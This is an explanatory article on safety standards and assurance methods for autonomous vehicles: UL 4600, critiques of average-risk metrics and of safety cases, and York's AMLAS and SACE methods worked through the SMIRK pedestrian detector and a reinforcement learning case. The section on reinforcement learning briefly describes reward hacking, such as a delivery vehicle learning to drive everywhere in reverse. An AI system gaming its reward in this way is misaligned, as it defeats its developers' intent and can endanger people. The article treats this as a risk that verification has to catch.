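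UL 4600 counts damage to property and the environment as losses, along with injuries to people and animals. It also highly recommends adding up the risks from all hazards, which ISO 26262 does not explicitly require. Suppose a car has 50 hazards, each of which causes one death per 5 billion miles. Each looks negligible, but together they cause one death per 100 million miles, close to the American average for human drivers.

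Two companies could still choose very different limits. One might aim to match human drivers and the other to be ten times safer, and both could conform if they argued their cases well enough.

### Koopman's case against relying on the average

Many companies define "safe" as safer than a human driver on average, a form of positive risk balance. Koopman considers this necessary but not sufficient. He and the law professor William Widen explain why in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024).

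It is hard to compare the safety of robotaxis and human drivers fairly. The average for American drivers includes older cars, driving in snow and drunk driving, while a robotaxi may be a new car on city streets in good weather. The type of road also matters. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest.

The software may also get credit for improvements that come from other equipment. Koopman and Widen imagine autonomous cars that cause 10% fewer deaths than the existing fleet, entirely because they all have automatic emergency braking. A person driving one of these cars would be safer still, so switching on the automated driver would make the car more dangerous. They cite a 2023 analysis by Goodall, in which early adopters of one automation feature had an estimated 11% more crashes with it switched on, after statistical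 adjustment.

Even a fair comparison would come too late to inform the decision to release a car, because it requires hundreds of millions of miles of driving. When Koopman and Widen were writing, robotaxi companies had each driven perhaps one to three million miles. In a later essay, *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman wrote that no company yet had enough data on deaths. A good record also might not last, since one faulty software update could cause crashes across a whole fleet.

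Koopman also objects that total deaths do not show who is harmed or how. In the same essay, he imagines that every American car becomes autonomous and annual road deaths fall from 40,000 to 10,000, but all 10,000 victims are children on marked crossings in school zones, hit by speeding cars that had just run a red light. He doubts that the public would call this a success. Courts do not judge drivers by their average either. A driver with a perfect record over 40 years is still responsible for a crash caused by running a red light while drunk.

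He proposes treating the average as one of several limits, all of which a vehicle must meet, so a good result on one cannot make up for failure on another. The other limits include no substantial increase in risk for any identifiable group of road users and no unjustified breaches of traffic law.

Such limits could lead to more deaths. Koopman and Widen cite the opposing view of Kalra and Groves, who argued in 2017 for deploying automated cars once they are even slightly safer than human drivers. In the school-crossing example, keeping human drivers would mean 30,000 more deaths a year. Koopman and Widen acknowledge that legal and ethical limits might reduce the net benefit, and possibly net safety. Koopman's reply is partly a prediction about what the public will accept, which does not establish what would be right. The objections about measurement are stronger because they matter even if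 one cares only about the total number of deaths.

UL 4600 does not impose these limits. A year after its third edition, Koopman and Widen proposed redefining "acceptable" to mean that a vehicle meets all its safety constraints.

### Independent assessment and what conformance shows

To conform to UL 4600, a company's development team must first check its own safety case, and an independent assessor must then review it. Under the first edition, the assessor mainly checked whether the safety case was complete and well formed. Koopman (2022) wrote in a post announcing the second edition that the assessor must now also judge the technical substance. For the snow argument, this could mean examining the weather records and the evidence that a car can stop safely in its lane.

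The assessor may work for the same company, provided the relationship is at arm's length, though Koopman recommends an outside firm. The company receives no special certificate for approval and does not have to announce it. Koopman told Mobility Engineering that only "the people in the room" know about it.

Conformance shows that the company has considered the prompts and that an independent assessor has accepted its argument, but not that the risk is below any publicly agreed limit. Koopman says that even an acceptably safe vehicle will have some crashes.

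UL 4600 is voluntary, but companies use it. Gatik, which runs driverless delivery trucks in North America, describes it as the foundation of its safety case framework. UL Standards & Engagement also promotes the standard as a way to meet the proposed BUILD America 250 Act. The bill would require manufacturers of automated trucks that cross state lines to make a safety case that their trucks are at least as safe as conventional ones. That requirement would supply the acceptance criterion that UL 4600 leaves open, although all of Koopman's objections would apply to a comparison based only on average risk.

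### The case against safety cases

Some critics doubt that safety cases are a good way to assure safety. Their best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost in Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that its safety case had missed the main dangers. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes him calling it essentially a "paperwork" exercise and "virtually worthless as a safety tool". MIT Energy Initiative's *risk management in the oil and gas industry* uses the accident to illustrate a culture in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it safe.

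Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, considers confirmation bias a central problem. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to overlook or explain away evidence that it is not. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, concluded from earlier research that it is extremely difficult, and may be impossible, to produce a safety case without this bias. Leveson also worries that regulators who start from the developer's argument may adopt the developer's way of thinking.

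Not everyone agrees that safety cases are especially prone to bias. On a mailing list for safety engineers, Peter Ladkin (2014) asked why, if the bias was such a big problem, it did not badly affect the people who approve civil aviation designs. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins have reviewed the debate and reject some objections to safety cases, such as the claim that companies only ever write them at the end of development, but they consider the risk of confirmation bias credible.

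*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists a lack of guidance on building effective arguments among the common criticisms of safety cases. UL 4600's hundreds of pages of prompts partly address this criticism. They also make it harder to leave out an awkward subject, because an assessor can ask why a particular item is missing. But a team can address every item superficially, and the list may omit an important hazard.

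A robotaxi accident in San Francisco shows how much still depends on the developer. In October 2023, another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked but struck her. After stopping, the robotaxi lost track of her and tried to pull over, dragging her underneath. Koopman and Widen reject the company's portrayal of this as an unforeseeable freak event. The third edition of UL 4600, published about six months earlier, had added material on the aftermath of crashes. UL Standards & Engagement's *Discussing Autonomous Trucking Standards with International Stakeholders* (2023) mentions hazards from vehicle functions that switch on after an incident and examples of crashed vehicles left in unsafe positions. These prompts could have led a team to ask whether a car should move after hitting someone, but the team would still have had to think of a person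 being trapped underneath.

SPIs address confirmation bias more directly, because they make a company collect evidence that could prove its claims wrong. A breach of a threshold set in advance is also harder to dismiss than a vague worry. But most of this evidence arrives after release, and the company chooses what to measure and where to set the threshold. If it had allowed for ten snow stops a year, nobody would have flagged the third. Ratiu and colleagues show how engineers can also challenge an argument on paper, by writing a counterclaim for each important claim and looking for evidence that supports the counterclaim.

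The assessor's independence matters a great deal because the assessor can challenge weak thresholds and superficial answers. The 2022 change was important because a review of form alone could have approved a well-organized safety case with the wrong evidence. But an assessor employed by the developer may still be under pressure to approve the product. The company need not publish the safety case or the assessment, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether the assessor resisted that pressure.

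There is also little evidence on whether any of this prevents accidents. Habli and colleagues point out that the same is true of most safety activities. A researcher could compare the crash records of companies that conform to UL 4600 with those of companies that do not, but no company has to disclose whether it conforms.

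## AMLAS: assuring a learned pedestrian detector step by step

ISO 21448 and UL 4600 both call for evidence that a learned component works well enough, but they leave engineers to decide how to produce it. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), from the University of York, sets out a six-stage method for producing it. Engineers develop the component and build its safety case at the same time, and they can return to an earlier stage whenever a later one goes wrong.

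SMIRK, the pedestrian braking demonstrator, is a detailed public example of AMLAS in use, though it runs only in a simulator. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published its complete safety case in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, along with the code and data. The team, from Swedish research institutions and companies, believes this is the first full use of AMLAS by people who did not write the method. They warn that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

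SMIRK has a radar and a camera. When the radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, the software sends the latest camera image to a neural network, which looks for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second network checks whether the image resembles the training data. A few hand-written rules then reject absurd results, such as a flying pedestrian. If the detection passes these checks, the car brakes as hard as it can.

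### Scoping

AMLAS covers only the learned component, so engineers first decide which of the whole system's safety requirements that component has to meet, whatever technology it uses. A requirement can be less demanding if another part of the system makes the component's job easier, for example if a second sensor can catch the network's mistakes.

Borg and colleagues used ISO 21448 to derive a single requirement for the car: SMIRK must brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. At a workshop, they identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, which could well be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It might also brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which the team called ghost braking. That can be fatal too, and the driver cannot counteract it. The team made the pedestrian recognition component responsible for controlling both hazards.

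SMIRK's ODD is deliberately very small. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with no other traffic. There is at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed. The sun is overhead, which removes low sun as a triggering condition.

In AMLAS, the component's safety case assumes that the engineers have correctly identified the system's requirements. The safety case for the whole system has to justify that assumption. As a partial safeguard against missed hazards, engineers must analyse the network's outputs for new kinds of failure and report any they find to whoever is responsible for the safety of the whole system.

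### Safety requirements

Engineers cannot directly test a network against "brake if, and only if, a collision is imminent", because the network only draws boxes on images and gives each box a confidence score. In the second stage, they therefore translate the requirement into something they can measure. Hawkins and colleagues use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend and what engineers can specify. Salay and Czarnecki found the same problem in ISO 26262.

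AMLAS requires engineers to justify their translation and have it checked, usually by expert review or simulation, but this does not close the gap. The translation must cover performance (how often the network is right) and robustness (whether it stays right when conditions such as lighting change).

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) works through the translation for a self-driving car that has to recognise stop signs. Engineers first decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. Dividing this by the number of stop signs in 1,000 miles gives the acceptable probability of missing any one sign. The camera takes many images of each sign, so the engineers work out how many of those images the network must get right for the car to respond. They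 also calculate how far away the network must recognise the sign, based on the car's top speed and how well it brakes in bad road conditions.

In this example, the network must detect a stop sign in 95% of the images taken within 80 metres of it. It may report a sign that isn't there in less than 1% of images, and it must locate real signs to within 1.2 metres. Paterson and colleagues convert these requirements into a minimum of 0.90 for mean average precision, a standard score that combines missed objects, false alarms and badly placed boxes. The network has to reach this score in rain, fog and glare, and when something hides up to half the sign.

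Much of this depends on judgement, because someone has to choose the human benchmark and decide how far a score on test images reflects danger on the road. Paterson and colleagues give no figures for the early steps, so readers cannot check whether the 95% follows from them.

Like a detector's overall error rate, an average over images can hide a serious gap. If mistakes were scattered at random, recognising stop signs in 95% of images would be enough, because the car gets many chances to see each sign. But the network could also be right in 95% of images if it failed to recognise one sign in every 20, in any image, perhaps because of graffiti. The car would then drive through those junctions without stopping.

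Borg and colleagues wrote two general requirements for SMIRK's component. It must identify pedestrians whenever the radar predicts a collision within four seconds, and it must reject false alarms that do not resemble the training data. They added six performance targets:

- It identifies pedestrians within 80 metres with 93% accuracy.
- It misses no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres.
- It produces false positives in no more than 0.1% of images, within 80 metres.
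- In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, it misses a pedestrian within 80 metres no more than once.
- It locates pedestrians to within 50 centimetres.
- It processes at least ten images per second.

Four robustness requirements extend this to every situation in the ODD and to pedestrians of any size, appearance or upright posture. The design does not cover people sitting or lying on the road.

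The target for sequences guards against clusters of misses, and it is stricter than it looks. If misses were random, a 7% miss rate would produce two or more misses in about 4% of sequences, so the network would have to keep its miss rate to about 3% to meet the target.

The four-second limit came from the design of an earlier braking system, and the team checked it against braking distances. A car at 70 km/h covers 78 metres in that time, which fits the 80 metres in several of the targets. The 93% came from the AMLAS guidance, where Hawkins and colleagues had used it only as an illustration. Borg and colleagues then confirmed through a feasibility study and simulator tests that the figure was good enough for SMIRK. The team reversed the order of the stop-sign example by choosing a target and then checking that the car worked, without first deciding how many collisions would be acceptable.

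### Data

Under AMLAS, engineers write requirements for the training data before they collect any, since the data partly take the place of a specification. The data must be relevant to the place of use, cover the full range of conditions, be accurately labelled and be suitably balanced. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, 93.6% of the training data for a DeepMind model for detecting kidney failure came from men.

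Covering every condition soon becomes impractical. With 43 types of road sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, there are 16,856 combinations. Engineers may leave gaps, but they have to explain why the gaps do not matter.

They then produce three separate datasets. Developers train the network on the development data and check it with the internal test data. They never see the verification data, which a different team collects to find realistic ways to make the network fail. If developers saw these images, they might fix the network's failures on them without fixing the underlying weakness.

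Borg and colleagues generated all their data in the simulator. They ran 616 scenarios with each of eight human figures, 4,928 in total, varying the speed, direction and distance. Another 100 scenarios showed a sphere, cube, cone, pyramid or cylinder crossing the road. The images and labels took up about 185 gigabytes. The simulator recorded exactly where each figure was, so nobody had to label the images by hand.

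The team used different pedestrian figures in each dataset. The network was trained on two men and a woman. The internal test used another man and woman, in 139,526 images. The final test used 208,884 verification images of a businesswoman, a boy and a male construction worker, and no child or construction worker had appeared in the earlier data. This was a demanding test of whether the network had learned to recognise people in general, although eight figures are very few.

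The examples without pedestrians were weaker. They made up only about 2% of the development data, and most showed an empty road. The only object the network could learn to ignore was the cylinder. A simulator shows only what somebody adds to it, and nobody had added dogs, road signs or blowing rubbish. Borg and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave open the question of how to specify such examples in synthetic data. SMIRK's false-alarm figures are therefore weak evidence of how often it would raise false alarms on a real road.

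### Model learning

During training, developers must log their main decisions and the reasons for them. They test each candidate network on the internal test data and choose the one that best balances the requirements. If none passes, they go back to the data or the requirements.

Borg and colleagues chose YOLOv5s, an open-source object detector with 191 layers and about 7.5 million parameters, because it balanced speed and accuracy well. They trained it from scratch in ten passes through the training images. They set the confidence threshold for counting a detection at 0.448, which kept false positives to 0.1% on images set aside from the development data. A lower threshold produces more false alarms, and a higher one misses more pedestrians.

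On the internal test data, the false-positive rate was 0.42%, about four times the limit. The network had mistaken unfamiliar cones and spheres for people. SMIRK uses a second network, an autoencoder, to catch such errors. It compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. Because it learned only from the training images, it reconstructs similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large reconstruction error suggests that the image is unlike the training data. This out-of-distribution detector reduced the false-positive rate to 0.012%.

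When the team gave the autoencoder whole images, it showed promise at detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but the background drowned out small objects such as cones. The team therefore gave it only the area around each detected object, stretched to a standard shape. The autoencoder was also unreliable at close range, so they switched it off for objects less than ten metres away.

### Verification

In the fifth stage, people who did not develop the network test it against every requirement. For SMIRK, engineers from the company Infotiv did this with the verification data. AMLAS also allows mathematical proof, but Borg and colleagues judged the available methods too immature for a network this complex. Such proofs can also be hard to interpret. Hawkins and colleagues point out that even if small changes to the pixels of one image provably cannot alter the network's answer, we learn little about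 how it will perform in rain.

The table compares the results on the verification data with the limits in SMIRK's requirements. The percentages in the first three rows are shares of all images at that distance.

| Measure | Limit | Network alone | With out-of-distribution detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
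| False positives within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The network also located pedestrians accurately, to within 12.8 centimetres. The verification team concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements once it included the out-of-distribution detector. But the team applied a 3% limit to the sequences in the last row, although the requirement allows only 1%, and the paper does not explain why. Under the 1% limit, the network with the detector fails on sequences, and without the detector it fails on false positives.

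The out-of-distribution detector also rejected 2,762 correct detections of pedestrians, and 2,546 of these were of the construction worker. With the detector, the number of images in which SMIRK missed him rose from 54 to 2,600, while the number in which it missed the businesswoman rose only from 74 to 87. Presumably the construction worker looked too different from the three people in the training data.

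All the rejections happened within 50 metres of the car. At that distance, the published counts imply that SMIRK missed the construction worker in 8% to 9% of images, above the 7% limit, although the average was well below it. A safety measure had produced a weakness similar to the one in Koopman and Widen's hypothetical example of a car that fails to recognise construction workers. Borg and colleagues looked most closely at children, the group with the lowest overall accuracy, and showed that SMIRK met the limits for them within the required distances.

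The verification team also measured accuracy for pedestrians only partly visible at the edge of the image. With the out-of-distribution detector, SMIRK missed them in more than a fifth of those images. There were too few such images to affect the average much.

Other errors were less serious than they looked. The team counted a detection as correct only if the overlap between the network's box and the true box was at least half of their combined area. Without the out-of-distribution detector, the network produced 990 false positives across all distances, but 512 of these were badly outlined real children, nearly all more than 80 metres away. Braking for a child on a collision course would be right even if the box were the wrong size. A false positive is therefore not necessarily ghost braking, and engineers have to test the whole car as well.

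### Deployment

In the final stage, engineers install the network in the larger system and test whether that system meets its safety requirements. They also list the errors they expect from the network and design the system to cope with them. For example, if the network stops detecting a pedestrian for a few images, the software can assume that the person is still there. Once the system is in use, it must monitor whether the engineers' assumptions, such as good lighting, still hold.

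Borg and colleagues tested SMIRK in 25 scenarios with pedestrians and 13 with simple shapes. They chose the scenarios from 2,754 possible combinations of conditions so that they covered the conditions in pairs. They then repeated the tests with random changes of up to 10% in the numerical settings. SMIRK braked for every pedestrian and never for a shape.

In two of the 25 original pedestrian scenarios, the car still hit the person. In one, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards the car while it was travelling at 16 metres per second, and braking barely reduced its speed. In the other, the pedestrian started 15 metres away, and SMIRK slowed the car from 11 to about 3 metres per second before impact. Both tests counted as passes because the requirement was only to brake. That may be reasonable when a person appears so close to the car, but the car's safety also depends on how often this happens.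 AMLAS leaves that question to the people who set the system's requirements.

If SMIRK rejects an object as unfamiliar, it leaves the decision to the driver instead of braking. This makes sense for driver assistance, as long as the driver is paying attention. In a driverless car, carrying on towards an unfamiliar object could be the most dangerous response, so engineers could not reuse this part of the safety case unchanged.

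### Argument patterns and the 34 artefacts

AMLAS provides an argument pattern for each stage, which is a GSN diagram with blanks that engineers fill in with details of their component. The first pattern's top claim is that the component meets the safety requirements assigned to it in the defined environment. Two branches support the claim, one about how the engineers developed the component and one about how they deployed it.

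The development branch contains the claims that the measurable requirements are a valid translation of the original ones and that the network meets them. Each requirement has its own verification argument, supported by testing, proof or both. Separate arguments about the data and the training give reviewers more reason for confidence.

The method has 34 artefacts, labelled A to Z and then AA to HH. Twelve are the six blank patterns and the six completed arguments. The other 22 include the descriptions of the system and its environment, the requirements, the three sets of data, the trained network, the logs and the test results. In SMIRK's safety case, H is the requirements on the network, P is the verification data and Z is the results.

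The labels let a reviewer trace a claim to its evidence. A reviewer who compares H with Z can find the mismatch between the 1% and 3% limits. But the patterns do not detect such mistakes, so a reviewer still has to check each link.

Assuring even this small system took a two-year project and resulted in a large safety case. Borg and colleagues also found that companies were very reluctant to attach their names to anything that might suggest liability. To keep the project going, the team removed most of the information about which company had contributed what.

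### Limits and critics

AMLAS focuses on offline supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples before release and then stays the same. AMLAS works best when the task is well defined and each example has a correct answer, such as a box around a pedestrian. Paterson and colleagues say they are mainly concerned with conventional networks such as image classifiers, not large language models. The requirements stage would be much harder for a general-purpose model whose users choose the task.

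The method also depends on others to identify the system's hazards and decide how much risk is acceptable. Hawkins and colleagues suggest basing acceptance criteria on existing systems, standards or the views of experts and users, but do not set a limit.

*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) criticises AMLAS for concentrating on development and not fully addressing systems that learn or adapt in use. The researchers, from the University of Warwick and the self-driving company Wayve, also say that the evidence is costly to produce and that engineers must do most of the work by hand. They propose a competing template, but the SMIRK project supports their point about cost. York does offer a prototype tool that assembles the safety case as engineers add artefacts, according to the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's page *Assurance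 of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*.

Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues (2023) argue in *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* that systems whose behaviour changes in use need assurance that continues while they run. AMLAS partly meets this need by requiring the system to monitor the network's inputs and outputs, and engineers to repeat the deployment stage when they update the component. But Hawkins and colleagues refer readers to other guidance for evidence that the component remains safe in operation.

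Researchers still refer to AMLAS in work on newer systems. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026), which covers driving models that combine vision, language and action, lists AMLAS and York's BIG argument among recent assurance methods.

### Extending AMLAS to reinforcement learning

York researchers have adapted the method for reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. The software generates its own experience as it acts, so there is no fixed set of labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the three data sets with plans for training, internal testing and verification. The four data requirements now apply to the simulator and how it is used. For instance, the simulator must reproduce the vehicle's movements accurately and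 cover the conditions the vehicle will meet.

Reinforcement learning also brings the risk of reward hacking, in which the software earns a high reward by behaving in a way its developers did not want. Imrie and colleagues imagine a delivery vehicle that learns to drive everywhere in reverse, which could be dangerous depending on how it carries its load. Verifiers therefore need to judge safety by measuring what the vehicle does, separately from the reward.

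The researchers tested their method on a simulated vehicle that had to reach a destination while avoiding an obstacle and limiting its time in unsafe zones. It had to succeed in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones and hit the obstacle in no more than 10% of missions. In the developers' 1,000 trials, it succeeded in 60.2%, averaged 15.9 time steps in unsafe zones and hit the obstacle in 7.6%. The developers judged these results good enough to send the vehicle for verification.

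The verifiers got similar results from 500 ordinary trials, but they also ran 250 in which the vehicle started 20 to 30 centimetres from the obstacle. The success rate in these 250 trials fell to 57.6%, and the average time in unsafe zones rose to 23.5 steps. Imrie and colleagues concluded that the vehicle failed two of its three requirements and advised the developers to return to the third stage and reconsider their plans.

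The earlier passes were also weaker than they seemed. With 1,000 trials, the margin of error on the success rate is about three percentage points, so a result of 60.2% does not establish that the true rate is at least 60%. An average of 15.9 time steps does not show that the vehicle stayed within the limit of 20 on every mission. As with SMIRK's sequences, the developers tested a more lenient requirement than the one they had written.

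## SACE: assuring a whole autonomous system in its environment

SACE, the companion to AMLAS from York, is a method for working out the whole-system safety requirements that AMLAS starts from. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) describes eight stages, from the first concept of a vehicle or robot to the evidence that the finished machine is safe. As in AMLAS, engineers finish each stage by filling in a GSN argument pattern, and the completed patterns together form a safety case.

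The top claim in that safety case is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. Two claims support it: the system is safe in the conditions its engineers planned for, and it remains safe if it leaves those conditions. SACE's patterns cover the parts of the argument that autonomy affects most. Hawkins and colleagues assume that the company already runs an ordinary safety process alongside SACE for everything else, such as worn brakes or battery fires.

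Version 1.1 of SACE came out on 27 July 2026. Hawkins, Osborne and colleagues (2022) published the first issue under the same title. The main changes are to the last stage, on verification. Stages 2 and 7, which differ most from ordinary safety engineering, are unchanged.

### Describing where the system will work

In Stage 1, engineers list what the system will do by itself, define its operational domain model (ODM) and describe the scenarios it will meet. The ODM serves the same purpose as a car's ODD, but the term also suits machines such as drones and insulin pumps.

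The right level of detail for an ODM is hard to choose. An office robot's ODM that lists only "doors" is too coarse, because lidar, which measures distance with laser light, may not detect a translucent door. The ODM for a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area needs separate entries for adults and children. But every extra detail multiplies the combinations that engineers have to analyse.

Nobody can list every scenario on a city street, so some scenarios within the ODM will be ones no one has thought of. ISO 21448 places this problem in its area 3. Engineers can miss fewer scenarios by running simulations, checking the list against field data and having people with varied experience review it.

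### Finding hazards in decisions

Stage 2 uses a simple model in which an autonomous system senses its surroundings, understands them, decides what to do and acts. With most older machines, a person makes the decisions or programmers have fixed them in advance. Safety engineers have managed the human decisions with training, procedures and supervision. Osborne, Hawkins and McDermid (2022) argue in *Analysing the Safety of Decision-Making in Autonomous Systems* that these methods do not carry over to a machine that selects its own action. They developed the analysis used in this stage.

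Analysts first break a scenario into steps. At some steps the system needs information about its surroundings, and the analysts express this need as a yes-or-no question. At others it has to choose between options. For each choice, the analysts work out what would happen under each combination of the true state of the world, the state recorded in the system's internal model (its "belief state") and the option chosen.

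One example in SACE is a self-driving car turning right at a British roundabout, where it must give way to traffic from the right. The car can enter or wait, a cyclist may or may not be on the roundabout, and the car may or may not believe one is there. Hawkins and colleagues discuss only some of the eight resulting combinations, but the rest follow from the same method.

| Cyclist on the roundabout | Cyclist in the car's model | If the car enters | If the car stops and waits |
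|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | It may hit the cyclist | Safe |
| Yes | No | It may hit the cyclist | Safe, but only by luck |
| No | Yes | Safe, but only by luck | A vehicle behind may hit it |
| No | No | Safe | A vehicle behind may hit it |

SACE's standard form for a hazardous scenario records what the system is doing, the state of the environment and the decision. Here, the car is approaching a roundabout, a cyclist is on it to the right, and the car enters. The form omits the car's model because a wrong model is only one possible cause of that decision.

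The top two rows lead to the same hazardous scenario but need different remedies. If the car failed to detect the cyclist, the engineers have to improve its perception. If it detected the cyclist and entered anyway, the fault is in its decision-making, which even a perfect detector would not fix. The lucky outcomes also matter, because testers who counted only collisions would miss them.

The analysts can then consider severity. A collision at the roundabout might kill a cyclist but cause only minor injuries to people in another car. On an icy road, the impact could push that car into a fixed object and injure its occupants more seriously.

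ISO 21448 also covers unnecessary braking, but SACE gives engineers a systematic way to find such hazards because it has them check cautious options as well as bold ones. However, the table of combinations grows quickly. With n yes-or-no facts about the world, there are 2ⁿ true states, 2ⁿ states of the model and several options for each pair. Adding ice and a vehicle close behind to the roundabout example raises the total from 8 to 128, and ten facts would give more than two million. Analysts therefore have to decide which facts are relevant. For example, Osborne and colleagues would leave out a pedestrian on the footpath 20 metres behind the vehicle.

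The choice of question matters as much as the number of facts. Uber's software was tracking the woman in Tempe, so a table that recorded only whether an object was present would have shown the car's model matching the world. The error was in the predicted path, so the analysts needed to ask whether the object was about to enter the car's lane.

### A trial with delivery robots

Osborne and colleagues tried the analysis on small robots that deliver packages in a three-storey university building. In one scenario, a robot approaches a blind corner with an object in its way. Analysing 14 combinations led them to require the robot to slow to 0.25 metres per second and give audible and visible warnings. They also required the building's management system to enforce lower speeds near permanent blind corners.

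The researchers then used a hazard and operability study (HAZOP) to look for the causes of the hazardous outcomes. In a HAZOP, analysts apply guidewords such as "more" or "less" to each part of a design to prompt ideas about what could go wrong. The researchers limited theirs to the steps that could contribute to a bad decision. In all, they wrote 32 safety requirements, 29 for the robots and three for the building.

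For comparison, Osborne and colleagues also carried out a full HAZOP of every step. It ran to 834 lines and produced no additional requirements for the robots. This is reasonable evidence that the shorter analysis saves work, but much weaker evidence that it finds every hazard. Both analyses used the same diagrams of the robots' tasks, so both would have missed anything the diagrams left out. The same team did both analyses, on one robot system in a building the team could largely control. They do not claim the results would generalise.

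The ratings also depend on judgement. Osborne and colleagues rated stopping and waiting at the blind corner as "safe but inefficient", whereas SACE lists a possible obstruction hazard in its example of an office robot that stops for an object. The shorter analysis drops outcomes rated safe, so if a stopped robot could block a corridor during a fire, it would end before covering that hazard.

### From hazardous scenarios to a design

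In Stage 3, engineers write the safe operating concept, which specifies how the whole system must behave to control the hazardous scenarios. For example, it might require the car to give way to any cyclist already on the roundabout. These requirements describe behaviour that someone outside the car could observe, and requirements for the brakes and sensors come later.

The safe operating concept can also include a reduced operating domain, which sets tighter limits for when something has gone wrong. For example, if a passenger shuttle's long-range sensors fail, it can still take its passengers to a safe place, but only at low speed.

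In Stage 4, engineers turn the requirements into more detailed ones at each level of the design, for example from the car to its perception system and then to its cyclist detector. At every level, they have to explain why the more detailed requirements preserve the intent of those above. They can use AMLAS when a requirement reaches a learned component.

In Stage 5, developers justify the design. They have to consider how the system will handle surprises in its environment, how it will tolerate internal faults, and how a runtime monitor will check its behaviour against set limits while it operates. Backup components need to differ from the originals, since two identical detectors would probably miss the same cyclist.

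A design can meet every requirement and still do something dangerous, so in Stage 6 engineers search for hazards that the design has introduced. Hawkins and colleagues adapt the HAZOP guidewords for this. "Part of" could mean that the system detects only part of an object, and they suggest a new guideword, "erroneous but credible", for information that is wrong but plausible. In one example, a shuttle uses cameras to judge its distance from the footpath. The cameras work poorly in strong, low sun, so the shuttle might drive too close to pedestrians. If the engineers change the design in response, they have to repeat the search.

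### Beyond the edge of the domain

All this work applies only inside the ODM. Stage 7 covers a system that leaves it because conditions change suddenly, the boundary is vague, or the system fails to notice the boundary or hand over control in time.

Suppose the ODM of the car at the roundabout sets a maximum intensity of rain and excludes floods. The car first has to recognise when the rain is too heavy. In SACE's example, it can't measure the limit directly, but it has a rain sensor for its automatic windscreen wipers. The engineers therefore treat the wipers' switch to their rapid setting as the edge of the domain. This happens in lighter rain than the ODM's limit, so the approximation errs on the side of safety, although the car will sometimes stop driving itself in rain it could have handled.

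Engineers have to check that the car recognises the edge of its operating domain as it approaches from inside, crosses it, approaches from outside and comes back in. Each time, the car might react too early or too late, misjudge its position relative to the edge, or hold its classification as inside or outside for too short or too long a time. In showery weather, the rain could hover around the threshold and make the car switch back and forth. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that the system could treat the car as outside for a minimum period.

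A substitute measurement like this covers only one condition. Water can lie on a road after the rain has eased and the wipers have slowed, so the engineers would need another way to detect a flood. A car limited to motorways also has to recognise that it is leaving its domain when an accident closes the lanes and traffic moves onto a minor road.

The next task is to make it safe for a car to cross the ODM's boundary. The car can be inside or outside the ODM, and it can be driving itself or not, which gives four states and 12 possible moves between them. It should never make the two moves in which it starts driving itself outside the ODM. If it is already driving itself when it leaves the ODM, the risk rises, and it should not remain in that state for long.

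Handing control to a driver is safe only if the driver can take over in time. Hawkins and colleagues cite a finding that drivers took around 35 seconds to stabilise the steering after taking over. At 70 mph, a car travels about 1.1 kilometres in that time, so a handover would not help in a flash flood. UL 4600 does not cover whether the driver gets enough notice, but SACE does, because it requires engineers to identify how a handover could be unsafe. People are also bad at watching a machine for long periods, lose skills they rarely use, and may override a car that is behaving safely because they don't understand what it is doing.

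Finally, the engineers choose a minimum risk strategy for operating outside the domain and verify that the system carries it out. The best strategy is often to return to the domain, as a submersible that has sunk too deep can do by rising. A car caught in heavy rain may be unable to return, and SACE does not specify what it should do instead. In a flood, stopping might leave the passengers in rising water, while driving on might mean losing control.

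The strategy must account for the risks that the people involved are prepared to accept. Hawkins and colleagues point out that the people who bear a risk often do not decide whether it is acceptable. For example, automotive engineers judge the risks to passengers and other road users. The guidance recommends recording and communicating the basis for their judgement, which is much less than asking the people at risk for their consent.

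Stage 7 also has two built-in limits, which Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge. Engineers can analyse only the outside conditions they can imagine, and the system must interpret those conditions with the sensors it already has.

### Verification and the 2026 changes

In Stage 8, engineers produce evidence that the system meets its safety requirements. They can test the system, including in simulation, or use formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a model of the system meets the requirements. Tests can use the real machine but cannot cover every situation. A proof covers every situation in the model, but the model may not match the real machine or its environment. Hawkins and colleagues recommend formal verification only in combination with testing.

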